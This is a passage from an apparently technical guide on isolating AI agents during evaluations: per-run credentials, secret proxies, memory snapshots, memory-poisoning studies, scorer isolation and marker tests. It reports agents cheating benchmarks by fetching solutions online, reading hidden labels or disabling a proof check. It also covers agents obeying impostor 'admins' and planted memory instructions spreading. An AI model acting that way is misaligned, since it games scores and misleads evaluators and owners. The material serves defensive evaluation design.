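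Agents can also use one route when the other is closed. After the *Avalon-M1* trainers removed the history from one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the solution from GitHub. In an audit of 60 SWE-bench Pro runs with both routes open, Liu and colleagues counted 19 in which a Qwen model cheated. The model used the history in 17 of those runs and the network in seven, so it used both in at least five. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) likewise concludes that closing only one route is not enough.

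To separate the effects, an evaluator would have to run one model on the same prompts with both routes open, with both closed, and with each closed alone. None of these studies reports such a test on SWE-bench Pro. Evaluators can close both routes without waiting for that test, since removing later history doesn't change the files the agent has to repair.

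## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

Network rules control which services an agent can contact. Each service then controls what the agent can do there, usually by checking a credential sent with each request. If twenty agents send the same credential, the service treats them as one user, even if they run on separate machines and networks.

### Name, credential and authority

An agent has a name that it displays, a credential that services check, and authority that its owner has granted. People easily confuse the three because they usually go together.

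A display name is only text and doesn't prove who is using it. In Agents of Chaos, a non-owner took over Ash under the display name "Chris". An Infosecurity Magazine opinion article, *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, discusses a similar weakness on the web. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests. Meta's agent, Muse, does not send this text, but any program could, so Amazon would learn only what a visitor claims to be.

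A credential is something a service can verify, such as a password or a signed token. But according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a static key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it.

An agent's authority is what its owner wants it to be able to do, which is often less than its credential permits. Ash's mail credential gave access to the whole mailbox. Chris had not authorised Ash to show the messages to strangers, but only Ash's judgement enforced that limit, and that judgement failed.

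### From launch to revocation

Suppose run 14 in a batch of twenty has to fix a bug in a private code repository. At launch, the platform requests a short-lived credential that names run 14. The agent shouldn't make this request itself, because it might ask for another run's identity.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to facts that a service can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and rechecking them at every critical operation. In an evaluation, these checks would also reveal whether someone had changed the model partway through a batch.

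The credential should permit only the actions that the task needs. Run 14 has to read one repository and propose a change, but not approve it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that agents managing infrastructure be able to propose a change, but that applying it require a separate permission and the same review that a person's change would get.

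The service records run 14's name with each action, and the platform revokes the credential when the run ends. The platform should revoke it even if the run ends normally, because a copy of the credential may survive in a log or a saved file.

Revoking a credential takes effect immediately only if services check for revocation. Otherwise a stolen copy works until it expires. If the evaluator stops run 14 after ten minutes and its credential lasts an hour, a copy works for another 50 minutes. A five-minute credential reduces that to five minutes at most, but twenty runs then need 240 renewals an hour, and an issuer outage of more than five minutes cuts off every run. The renewal mechanism also needs protection. Thakker warns that a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new credentials, is itself a long-lived secret if it is stored beside the short-lived credential.

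### How SPIFFE identifies a program

A program normally needs one secret to request another, so the platform has to deliver the first one some other way. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this problem by identifying a program from where and how it runs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists SPIFFE and its implementation SPIRE as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

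SPIRE has a central server and a helper program on each machine. The operator first registers a name, which might contain the evaluation and run number, and the conditions a program must meet to receive it, such as running in a particular Kubernetes sandbox. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.

When a program needs its identity, it connects to the helper through a local socket, without a password. The helper identifies the calling process through the machine's kernel, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registered conditions. If they match, the program receives a signed identity document, which it can replace before it expires.

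The document can be either a certificate or a token. A certificate is paired with a private key, and the program has to prove that it holds the key whenever it connects, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. A token is simpler to pass along, but anyone who copies it can use it, although it specifies which service should accept it. For OAuth, a common standard for granting programs limited access, NIST's blog post recommends an extension called DPoP, which similarly ties a token to a key.

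SPIFFE establishes which program is calling, but the service still has to decide what that program may do. If the task's own software and a command the model requested run in the same sandbox with the same properties, SPIFFE cannot distinguish them. Exposing the socket there gives the agent everything the identity permits. It is usually better to give each run a separate program outside the sandbox that holds the identity and makes approved requests for the agent.

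### One credential or twenty

The number of credentials affects what happens after a leak.

| | One shared by twenty runs | One per run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that a thief can impersonate after one leak | 20 | 1 |
| User in the service's log | The same for every run | The individual run |
| Effect of revoking a credential | Cuts off all 20 runs | Cuts off one run |
| Credentials to issue and revoke | 1 | 20 |

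Separate credentials also reduce the average loss, which spreading agents over separate hosts did not. Suppose each of twenty runs independently has a 1% chance of leaking its credential. The chance of at least one leak is about 18%, whether or not the runs share a credential. If they share one, any leak exposes all twenty runs, so the average number exposed is 3.6. If each run has its own, a leak exposes only that run, and the average is 0.2.

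Credential leaks are not really independent, because twenty copies of one model doing the same task may all print their credentials into the same public log. Giving each agent its own credentials helps less in that case, though the evaluator can still revoke them one at a time.

Separate credentials help less when their permissions overlap. In an evaluation with twenty runs, for example, if run 14's credential can read every run's storage, so can anyone who steals it, and the separate names only show which run's credential was stolen. The evaluator has to limit each credential to its own run's data.

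Investigators can sometimes tell which agent made a request even when agents share a credential. If each run has its own proxy, they can match the proxy's records to the service's log by time and address, though two runs that make the same request in the same second will look identical. But if an evaluator finds one agent misusing a shared credential, like the one OpenAI's agents had for their package store, they have to either leave the credential active or revoke it and interrupt the whole batch.

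If one issuer signs all twenty credentials with the same key, anyone who steals that key can forge a credential for any run. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged credentials with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The signing key therefore belongs on a system that no sandbox can reach.

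### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Developers often pass a secret to a program as an environment variable to keep it off disk. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can execute commands can read the variables too. NVIDIA's red team found secrets in environment variables, command histories, configuration files and code repositories. In some tests, network controls stopped the team from sending secrets out directly, but the team got the agent to reveal them in the chat. Leaving secrets in a sandbox is therefore unsafe even when its network is closed.

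METR's Hawk platform keeps its most valuable credentials, those for calling the model, in trusted components outside the sandbox. The process that contains the harness, which Hawk calls the runner, makes every model call. It sends each call to an internal gateway with a short-lived token belonging to the person who launched the evaluation, so even the runner never holds the model provider's key. The sandbox has neither a key nor the gateway's address, and Hawk rejects any evaluation whose configuration sets a key.

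An agent in this set-up cannot leak the provider's key, because it has no access to a copy. It can still run up a large bill by prompting the runner to make repeated calls, and preventing this requires a limit on calls. The runner's token identifies a person, not a run, so the gateway cannot determine from the token alone which of that person's runs made a call.

Some tasks need a credential for an outside service, such as a private collection of models on the website Hugging Face. Hawk can add the credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The evaluator writes a rule that names the host, the permitted paths (the parts of the address after the host's name) and the secret to use. The agent's program sends a request without the secret, and the run's proxy, outside the sandbox, compares the request with the rules in order. If a rule with a secret allows the request, the proxy puts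 the secret in the authorisation header, replacing whatever the program put there, and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. The proxy also strips cookies from the request and the reply, so the service can't use one to give the sandbox a login session.

The agent never sees the secret in normal use, but it can still do whatever the rule and the account together allow. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority for them, and Thakker applies the term to a proxy that adds credentials to every request an agent makes. An agent that has been tricked into deleting files can delete them through such a proxy as easily as with its own key.

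METR describes several further limits. If a page repeats the request's headers in its reply, the agent receives the secret, so the rule should cover only the paths that the task needs. Path matching is also case-sensitive, so an earlier rule can't reliably keep the secret off part of a site. And if the agent has a different key, it can put that key elsewhere in the request, and the key will reach the service. METR therefore says that the rule restricts which paths the agent can use, but not which account.

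The account's permissions provide a second limit. For copying a private GitLab repository, METR recommends a token that can only read repositories, and rules for the two addresses that copying uses. If the rules are too broad, the token still can't change anything.

Hawk gives each run its own proxy, but runs may share secrets. In METR's Hugging Face example, the evaluator names one secret for the whole evaluation, so every run would use the same Hugging Face account. Each proxy's log shows which run made a request, but Hugging Face's own log would not. Where a service can issue short-lived credentials, Thakker recommends a proxy that verifies the agent's identity, obtains a credential for that one call and adds it to the request. This won't work with a service that accepts only fixed keys, though the evaluator may be able to create one key per run.

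Storing a secret separately helps only if the agent can't reach the store. Thakker warns that a vault on the agent's own machine does not protect the secret.

### Test accounts for email, chat and cloud services

Some evaluations need accounts that an agent can use as an employee would. Evaluators should create these accounts for the test instead of lending the agent their own. If an agent used an evaluator's account, the service could not distinguish the agent from the evaluator, and the agent would have access to everything the evaluator does.

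For email, each run can have a mailbox on a domain that the evaluator controls, with delivery restricted to other test addresses. An agent that writes to its full contact list, as Ash did, then reaches nobody outside the test. In chat, each agent needs its own account and each group needs its own server. Ash could remove people from Discord only because it had an administrator role, so an agent should have that role only if the task is about administration.

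Cloud accounts carry more risk because an agent can use one to start machines, spend money and create more credentials. With a separate account or project for each run, the evaluator can set a spending limit and shut down everything the agent created in one step. The agent should not have permission to create users or keys, because a key it creates may keep working after the platform revokes the original.

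Account recovery can undo this separation. If the password resets for twenty chat accounts go to one mailbox, anyone who can read that mailbox can take over all twenty accounts, so the recovery addresses belong in the connection graph too.

An agent can also learn that it is in a test from the name of an account, such as "eval-run-14" for a mailbox. To avoid this, the evaluator can give accounts ordinary names and keep a private list of which account belongs to which run.

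### Verifying owners and other agents

NVIDIA's testers often claimed to be "admin users" or to be debugging, and the agents regularly complied. Agents that didn't respond to unauthorised users were significantly harder to test. An evaluator can get this protection by having the chat software check each sender's permanent account number and drop messages from anyone not on an approved list before the model reads them. The check works the same way in every channel and doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

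After verifying the account, a service still has to decide what the sender may ask for. Thakker recommends that an agent doing a job for an organisation act under its own identity, and that an agent working for one person send both its own identity and that person's. The service then allows only what both the agent and the person may do. If a test assistant can edit calendars but the simulated user can only read them, the assistant can only read them while working for that user. The log includes both names, so a reviewer can see who asked and which agent acted.

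For riskier actions, the platform can ask a person for approval through a separate system. This works only if the requests are rare. If twenty agents each trigger six requests an hour, someone has to answer one every 30 seconds. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. It also warns that an agent can use a request for help to ask for a password, so owners, including simulated ones, should never enter a password in a chat.

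Agents can verify one another in much the same way. The message service can use the credential it checked to attach the sender's identity to each message, so that no agent can impersonate another. A message from a verified agent may still be unsafe to follow, because that agent may be following an attacker's instructions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, agents also often continued unsafe work that they took to be their own. The recipient's permissions should therefore stay the same whoever sends the message.

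### NIST's work on agent identity by late 2026

ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started the programme in February, and that one of the programme's three pillars includes agent security and identity. The more detailed publications on identity come from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE).

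| Publication | Date | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper by Booth and colleagues | February 2026 | Draft; comments closed 2 April | Scope of a possible project on agent identity |
| *Back to the Future* | August 2026 | Blog post | Common mistakes with agents' credentials |
| IR 8587 | September 2026 | Final | Protecting signed tokens of all kinds |
| *Design Tenets* | October 2026 | Blog post | Ten principles for agent identity systems |
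| Practice guide | Not yet published | Planned | Example systems and how to build them |

IR 8587, whose final version NIST (2026) announced on 15 September, is the only final guidance in the table. It is written for federal agencies and cloud providers, and its subjects include token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the reuse of stolen tokens, according to Help Net Security's summary. It isn't specifically about AI agents, but it covers access by automated services as well as people, so much of it should apply to credentials for individual runs.

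The ten principles in Booth et al. (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, are closer to an evaluator's needs. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter. The principles are design proposals, not requirements, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

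NIST also joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include confirming containment before agents resume work, and they refer to IR 8587. They cover incident response more than identity design.

The NCCoE project is at an early stage. Its concept paper drew more than 600 responses, but the notice for Galluzzo's (2026) November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still listed the demonstration project as "planned". The underlying standards are unsettled too. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring problem at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

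Booth and colleagues suggest use cases in office work, security and software development, but not evaluation platforms. An evaluator has an easier problem than Amazon has with visiting agents, because the evaluator controls both the agents and most of the services they use. A platform can issue one short-lived credential per run with existing tools, without waiting for a standard that works between companies.

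## Separating storage, memory and scoring data

Files an agent writes to disk remain after its run ends until someone erases them, and a later run may read them even if the platform has revoked the first run's credential. Evaluators therefore have to decide which files to keep after a run and who can access them.

### Erased or persistent storage

For independent runs, the simplest choice is storage that the platform deletes along with the sandbox. Every run starts from the same prebuilt image, so a file that one agent corrupts can't reach the next agent through the disk. The evaluator has to copy out the submission, transcript and logs before the platform deletes the disk, because investigators can't examine it afterwards.

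Long-lived agents need a persistent volume. An evaluator can't erase an agent's notes every night and still test whether it learns from its mistakes over a month. But the volume also preserves instructions an attacker planted, secrets the agent stole, and corrupted files, including instruction files like those Ash overwrote in Agents of Chaos.

Evaluators can also combine rebuilding with persistent storage. Every day, the platform rebuilds the operating system and installed software from the image, then attaches a small volume that contains only the agent's notes and work. This removes any malicious program in the system files but keeps the agent's memory. Each agent needs its own volume.

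### The life of a volume

The evaluator creates the volume from a known image and records its checksum, a short value that is computed from the contents and will almost certainly differ if they change. Copying another agent's volume is quicker, but it also copies any problems in that volume.

The platform then attaches the volume to one agent. In Kubernetes, the ReadWriteOnce access mode limits a volume to one machine, so two agents on the same machine could still share it. The ReadWriteOncePod mode prevents this by limiting the volume to one pod.

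A snapshot is a copy of the volume at one moment. The agent should pause while the platform takes the snapshot, because otherwise the copy may contain half-written files. The agent's credentials should not allow it to change or delete snapshots, and the snapshots should be stored where a failure of the agent's host can't destroy them.

To restore an agent, the evaluator creates a new volume from a snapshot and attaches it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) let each agent build up a memory over a simulated five-day working week and saved a clean copy of it. They restored that copy before every attack scenario so that one attack could not influence the result of the next.

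If something has gone wrong, the evaluator should stop the agent, detach the damaged volume and give investigators read-only copies before repairing anything. A volume doesn't include running programs or open connections, so investigators who need those have to save the virtual machine's working memory before the machine shuts down. The evaluator should limit access to the copies because they may contain stolen secrets.

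Destroying a volume's data requires destroying its snapshots too. If the platform encrypts each volume and its snapshots with a separate key, deleting every copy of that key makes them all unreadable, including any forgotten snapshots.

### A memory file altered on day 3

Suppose a platform takes a snapshot of an agent's volume at the end of each day. On the afternoon of day 3, a malicious email leads the agent to write a false rule into its memory file. A reviewer notices the rule on the morning of day 9.

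| Snapshot from the end of | Contains the false rule | Work lost by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | No | Day 2 to the morning of day 9 |
| Day 2 | No | Day 3 to the morning of day 9 |
| Day 3 | Yes | Day 4 to the morning of day 9 |
| Days 4 to 7 | Yes | Everything after the snapshot |
| Day 8 | Yes | The morning of day 9 |

The day 2 snapshot is the best one to restore, though doing so loses six full days and one morning of work. The reviewer doesn't know at first that the change happened on day 3, but can find out by comparing the memory file across snapshots to find the first one that contains the rule.

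A clean snapshot may no longer exist. If the platform keeps only the latest five, the reviewer has those from days 4 to 8, all of which contain the false rule. The platform would have to keep at least seven to retain the one from day 2. Evaluators should base the number of snapshots on how long a problem might go unnoticed, which is usually harder to predict than the cost of storage.

Restoring the volume doesn't change anything outside it. The malicious email is still in the mailbox, so the agent may read it again and write the same rule. Messages that the agent sent between days 3 and 9 have already arrived, and a thief who copied a credential still has it. Before restarting the agent, the evaluator should remove the email and replace any credentials that the agent could reach.

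The restoration also affects the results. Scores from the afternoon of day 3 until the restoration come from an agent with a corrupted memory, and the restored agent has a week less experience than others that started at the same time. The evaluator should report the restoration and not present the scores from before and after it as one continuous run.

### Memory as data and as instructions

A language model receives its instructions, its notes and the text of a stranger's email in one context, and any of them can influence its next action. An operating system can mark part of a computer's memory as data so that the processor won't execute it, but language models have no equivalent.

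Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four OpenClaw-style agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted data in this way. They point out that an instruction file guides the model but enforces nothing, so later text can override a security rule in the file. In all four agents, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages.

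Evaluators should treat anything an agent writes for itself to read later as both data and possible commands. They can keep the original instruction files read-only and let the agent write only to a separate memory file. If the study requires agents to edit their own instructions, the platform can save every version outside the sandbox. The harness and the services should set the agent's permissions, and nothing in either kind of file should be able to change them.

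Checking memory for commands is not enough, because a false fact can have the same effect. In one of Torres and colleagues' examples, an attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a coworker. The agent saves the address and later sends the coworker's mail to the attacker. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for hidden instructions, it detected 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise finds that existing defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions in content that a model reads) only partly cover attacks on memory.

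### How well defences stop memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it with 1,227 cases in *MemPoison*. Each case has an ordinary history, planted content and a later task for which the researchers know both the correct response and the one the attacker wants. They ran the cases with and without the planted content, on ten models and three designs of memory store, and repeated everything five times. The attacker could not edit the store directly, so the planted content arrived in a user's message, a tool's output or a message from another agent.

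The attacks have three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single entry is harmful on its face. At the second, several entries that each look harmless mislead the agent when combined. At the third, an entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as a request for a month-end report.

Without a defence, the agents gave the attacker's response in 62.6% of cases. The researchers tested twelve defences, five of which appear below.

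| Defence | All cases | Single entry | Several entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favouring reliable sources when retrieving | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Removing suspicious content from memory | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Checking consistency before saving | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Having a model judge entries before saving | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
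| Combination | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The combined defence checks entries before saving them, filters out unusual ones and favours reliable sources at retrieval. It lowered accuracy on clean tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. One filter, which rejects text that has a low probability under a language model, did much worse, cutting clean accuracy to 61.3% while 58.6% of the attacks still succeeded.

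A check before saving can miss entries that only become harmful later. Defences at retrieval can account for which entries come up together, which probably explains why favouring reliable sources worked so well against attacks that use several entries, though it did almost nothing against dormant attacks.

Tool outputs and messages from other agents caused more corruption than users' messages did. An evaluator who permits messages between agents should therefore check them before they enter long-term memory. Memory stores that kept the text intact were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were more resistant.

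These rates are for attacks the researchers wrote, so they don't measure how often memory poisoning happens in practice. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, had the highest rate of the ten models at 66.9%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

### Deleting the bad entry or restoring the volume

The reviewer on day 9 would probably prefer to delete the false rule and keep the week's work. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest this could work. When they kept the planted entries from being retrieved, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became clean, depending on the type of attack. But they knew exactly which entries to exclude, and the agent had not spent a week working with those entries.

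In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in a tool's output, then gave the agent a series of up to 60 ordinary tasks to see what happens when it continues working. They tested five memory systems this way and compared snapshots from before and after the planting to identify the original bad entries.

The planted instruction spread to new entries in all five memory systems. When an agent acts on the instruction, its record of that task can become another entry containing it. In tests with the model GPT-5.6-Luna on one kind of task, 18–40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved some of it from these newer entries. The range rose to 37–63% when the researchers refined the wording for each memory system. In those sessions, deleting only the original entry would have left planted content in memory.

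The reviewer should therefore restore the memory from day 2 and copy back only work that a person has checked, such as a finished piece of code. The agent's notes and summaries from the lost week are the riskiest files to bring back. Even the day 2 snapshot could be unsafe if the attack used several entries and the first ones arrived on days 1 and 2. A platform can make these entries easier to find by recording the source and date of every memory entry in a place the agent cannot reach.

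### State that survives by accident

Erasing each agent's own disk does not guarantee a clean start, because files can survive in several other places.

- Build caches keep compiled files, so a later run may use code that an earlier agent changed.
- Package caches keep downloads, uploads and any secrets inside them, as the cache that OpenAI's agents shared in July 2026 did.
- Logs can contain answers, credentials and error messages from the scorer.
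- Shared folders keep notes and half-finished solutions.
- Reused machines keep background processes, scheduled jobs and temporary files, even after someone has emptied the agent's working folder.

Rebuilding the sandbox from an image is safer than cleaning these places one by one, because cleaning misses whatever people forget. The rebuilt sandbox contains only what someone deliberately put in the image, although caches and folders outside it still have to be handled separately. If runs need a cache for speed, the platform can give each run a read-only copy with a temporary layer for its changes, then discard the layer when the run ends.

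The evaluator may also have left answers in the image. *Benchmark Contamination* lists solution text in task configuration files, remnants in containers, and the version histories that raised scores on software benchmarks. It argues that evaluators must check for this in every run, because a benchmark's developers cannot know what another evaluator's sandbox will contain. Its proposed disclosure form accepts "unknown" as an answer, which is better than an unverified assurance.

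### Keeping answers and scorers out of reach

Scoring can fail at several points between setting up a task and publishing the result. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides these failures into seven kinds. The table adds a precaution for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed answers | The agent can see hidden tests or labels | Add them only after the agent has stopped |
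| Altered scorer | The agent can change something that scoring relies on | Score on a separate machine |
| Undeclared input | The scorer uses files that the agent was not supposed to submit | Copy over only a fixed list of files |
| Forged score | The platform reads the score from a place the agent can write to | Let only the scorer write the score |
| Errors that count as passes | A crash, timeout or unreadable result becomes a pass | Never award a pass after an error |
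| Leaks between runs | Logs, feedback or leftover files reveal protected information | Limit what the platform releases, and reset everything else |
| Wrong target | The submission passes without doing the intended task | Review how the agent produced it |

Some scorers load an agent's submission from a file format that can execute code, so the agent's code can run during scoring even after the agent has stopped. Plain text or data-only formats avoid this.

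### BenchShield's test of six isolation mechanisms

Zheng and colleagues then asked which of these failures isolation can prevent. They selected 456 runs for human review from more than 31,000 public runs of three agent benchmarks. The reviewers found cheating in 314 of the 456 and divided it into 419 episodes across 178 task packages. The researchers then assessed whether each of six isolation mechanisms would, on its own, have made each episode impossible. They counted a mechanism as removing a failure from a package only if it would have blocked every episode in the package that involved that failure.

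| Mechanism, used alone | Effect |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the scorer | Removed 82–95% of each of the first four kinds of failure; the only mechanism to affect leaks between runs |
| Hiding scoring files until scoring starts | Achieved most of the same reduction in exposed answers |
| Read-only task files | Removed a third of altered-scorer failures; only narrowed the routes for undeclared inputs and forged scores |
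| Agent without administrator rights | Removed about half of exposed-answer and altered-scorer failures |
| Limits on system calls and privileges | Removed 2% |
| No outgoing network connections | Removed 2% |

Hiding scoring files worked because most exposed answers were files in the agent's environment. Making task files read-only helped less, because agents could still change the software around those files or put something harmful in the submission.

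None of the six mechanisms eliminated errors that count as passes or submissions that miss the intended task. Both problems depend on how the scorer interprets a result, not on who can access the scorer. In one theorem-proving task, the scorer ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the agent's project from scratch. The agent still received full marks for an invalid proof because its submission had switched off a check that the scorer relied on. In another task, an agent downloaded the hidden labels from a public website and copied its answers from them. The scorer could not distinguish the submitted file from an honest one.

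The network should still be blocked, despite the 2% figure. Most of the cheating in these three benchmarks used files inside the sandbox, but on SWE-bench Pro agents often found solutions online. The researchers also report that a fresh environment for every run removed none of the cheating, because in the cases they collected it happened within a run. Fresh environments are still worthwhile, because state left by one run can change the next run's score, as it did in Casheekar and Tangirala's replay.

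The percentages are also estimates, because the researchers did not rerun the agents with each mechanism in place. An agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. The typical first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, after the agent had done legitimate work, so the agent would often have had time to try something else.

Evaluators have to examine individual runs to catch the failures that isolation can't prevent. BenchShield combines platform records with the judgements of several AI reviewers, at a cost of $5–10 per run. Of 60 test runs with known cheating, it flagged 50, reached no verdict on eight and cleared none. In the other two, it reported that the task could be exploited but missed that the agent had exploited it. It also wrongly flagged three of 50 honest runs on exploitable tasks, so a person should check a flagged run before the evaluator discards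 its score.

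## Testing that the isolation holds

Even after an evaluator takes all these precautions, agents may still be able to reach one another, because the platform may not build what the configuration file specifies. The evaluator can check this before any agent starts by trying to pass something harmless from one sandbox to another. If it arrives, agents could send messages the same way.

### The marker test

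A marker is a random string that the evaluator creates for a single test. Suppose sandboxes 3 and 7 should be separate. The evaluator launches both exactly as in a real batch, but without a model, and sends commands through the interface the agents will later use.

| Step | Expected result | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 7 tries to read the marker before it exists | Fails | The test is picking up something else, such as an old copy |
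| Sandbox 3 creates the marker and reads it | Succeeds | There may be no marker to find, so later failures mean nothing |
| Sandbox 7 tries again | Fails | The sandboxes are connected |
| The evaluator connects the two on purpose and sandbox 7 tries once more | Succeeds | The test can't detect a leak |

The test ends with a deliberate connection because a mistyped address would otherwise make any pair of sandboxes look isolated. Sandbox 3 should read its own marker over the network, at the same address sandbox 7 will use. With only a local check, a web server that answers only its own machine would pass, and sandbox 7 would then fail to read the marker even on an open network.

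The evaluator repeats the test for every channel that could connect the agents. A batch with a package store and a chat server has five such channels.

| Channel | Where sandbox 3 puts the marker | What sandbox 7 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Network | On a small web server | Requesting the page from sandbox 3's address |
| Files | On its own disk and in every attached folder | Searching every folder it can read |
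| Package store | In a harmless test package | Downloading the package |
| Chat server | In a message to its own group | Reading that group's messages |
| Credentials | In a record that only run 3 may open | Opening the record with run 7's credential |

The connection graph defines the expected test results. If sandboxes 3 and 7 belong to the same team, their chat messages should get through, and failure to deliver them is also a fault.

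Markers need to be long and random. *DreamBench-SWE*, the benchmark of memory in software agents, scanned its results for hidden answers and flagged strings such as "1-based", which also appeared in material the agents were allowed to see. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) avoids this by using a different marker for every task, so that any appearance in the wrong place is unambiguous. Its evaluator searches nine places for them, including outgoing messages, memory, configuration files and scheduled jobs.

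The evaluator should also look for the marker after sandbox 3 has closed and a new run has started. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that work with files and office tools, destroys each container after one run. This keeps files left in a container from reaching a later run, but the benchmark's documentation does not assume that external services or shared host resources are independent. The evaluator can test an external service by leaving a marker there and checking whether the next run can find it.

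### Tencent's audit of public evaluations

Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, who tested in RogueHandoff-20 whether agents continue unsafe work, also investigated how such work might reach an agent. Their September 2026 audit covers 14 deployment cases from 15 public code repositories, including agents that write code, browse the web, or operate desktop and mobile software. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, saved 70 source and documentation files at fixed versions, and ran five probes on their own machines.

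The clearest leak was in mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source coding agent. Its Docker setup doesn't give each run its own network, so Docker puts all the containers on its default one. The researchers started two containers with the unmodified code and ran a small web service in one of them. From the other container, they read three fresh markers intact through that service.

The researchers used controls to rule out simpler explanations. The receiving container had no copy of the file, an attempt to read it before it was sent had failed, and the containers shared no folder. When the researchers switched off the receiver's network, the container could still run commands but the read failed, so the network had carried the markers.

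Harbor, another system for running agent evaluations, normally creates a separate Docker network for each session. In Harbor, the sending container could read its own marker, but the other container's request timed out. Both systems use ordinary Docker containers, so the different results come from how they set up their networks.

| Deployment | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent with default Docker settings | Probe | Three markers crossed between containers |
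| Harbor with Docker | Probe | Direct request to the other container failed |
| SWE-bench Pro scoring | Probe | One attempt could overwrite another's files in a shared workspace |
| τ-bench retail tasks | Probe | Two trials received independent data |
| WebArena with BrowserGym and AgentLab | Source code | Shared applications and accounts could carry information |
| Inspect's generated Docker settings | Source code | Sandbox network is off |

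Testing only the agents' sandboxes would miss the SWE-bench Pro leak, which was at the scoring stage. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, agents with separate browsers can still change the same shop or forum. Scheduling rules reduce this interference, but changes one agent makes to the application may remain for a later run.

The mini-SWE-agent result shows that information could travel between containers, but not that an agent has ever sent any. Wu and colleagues supplied the sender's address and used no model. In a real batch, one agent would have to leave a message, and another would have to find it and act on it. The researchers didn't test whether agents would do any of this, and they didn't test cloud platforms. They chose the 14 cases by hand, so the audit can't show how common such paths are.

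Evaluators have good reason to test their own set-up instead of relying on a benchmark's reputation. The published Terminal-Bench experiments, for example, run on Daytona, and Scale AI's version of SWE-agent runs on Modal, a cloud service. A result from Docker on a researcher's own machine is weak evidence about either.

### The run that DreamBench-SWE threw out

*DreamBench-SWE* gives agents tasks that they can solve only by remembering information from earlier sessions. After its first run, an adversarial audit found that the agents could read files outside their working folders. A second model, which processed the agents' memories between sessions, could run from the benchmark's main folder, where it could access the hidden tests and reference solutions. The benchmark's developer stopped using the first run's results as positive evidence and moved both models into containers.

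The new barrier was then tested with canaries, which are harmless marked files or credentials that show whether something has crossed a boundary. Here the canary was a file that neither model should have been able to read. All three tests passed. The agent's container could not see the benchmark's code, hidden tests, solutions or task records, and both models were blocked from the canary but could still do their work. Checking that they could still work matters because a container that can't run anything would also stop them from reading the canary.

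If the platform can't provide isolation, it also records a failure instead of running the agent. Otherwise, an agent could later run without isolation even though the canary tests had passed.

The audit showed that the agents could have reached the answers, but the scores from before and after the isolation fix aren't enough to tell whether they did. One memory system scored about 73% before the fix and 59% in an early table after it. The 59% came from only one of the three planned repetitions, and the system's final score on the original tasks was 72.7%.

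Canaries check only the routes that somebody thought to test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, which describes a kit for evaluating coding agents, concludes that "Passing canaries proved little". In its security tests, no attack broke through the container's own barriers, but nine serious attacks succeeded through things the host shared with the container, including the model server, resource limits, and host programs that handled files the agent had written.

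An evaluator should therefore add a test for each point where a trusted program interacts with something an agent controls. The kit's developers also checked that stronger isolation had not broken the scoring. On 481 tasks, every reference solution passed and every empty submission failed, just as they had before the last round of changes.

### Counting probes

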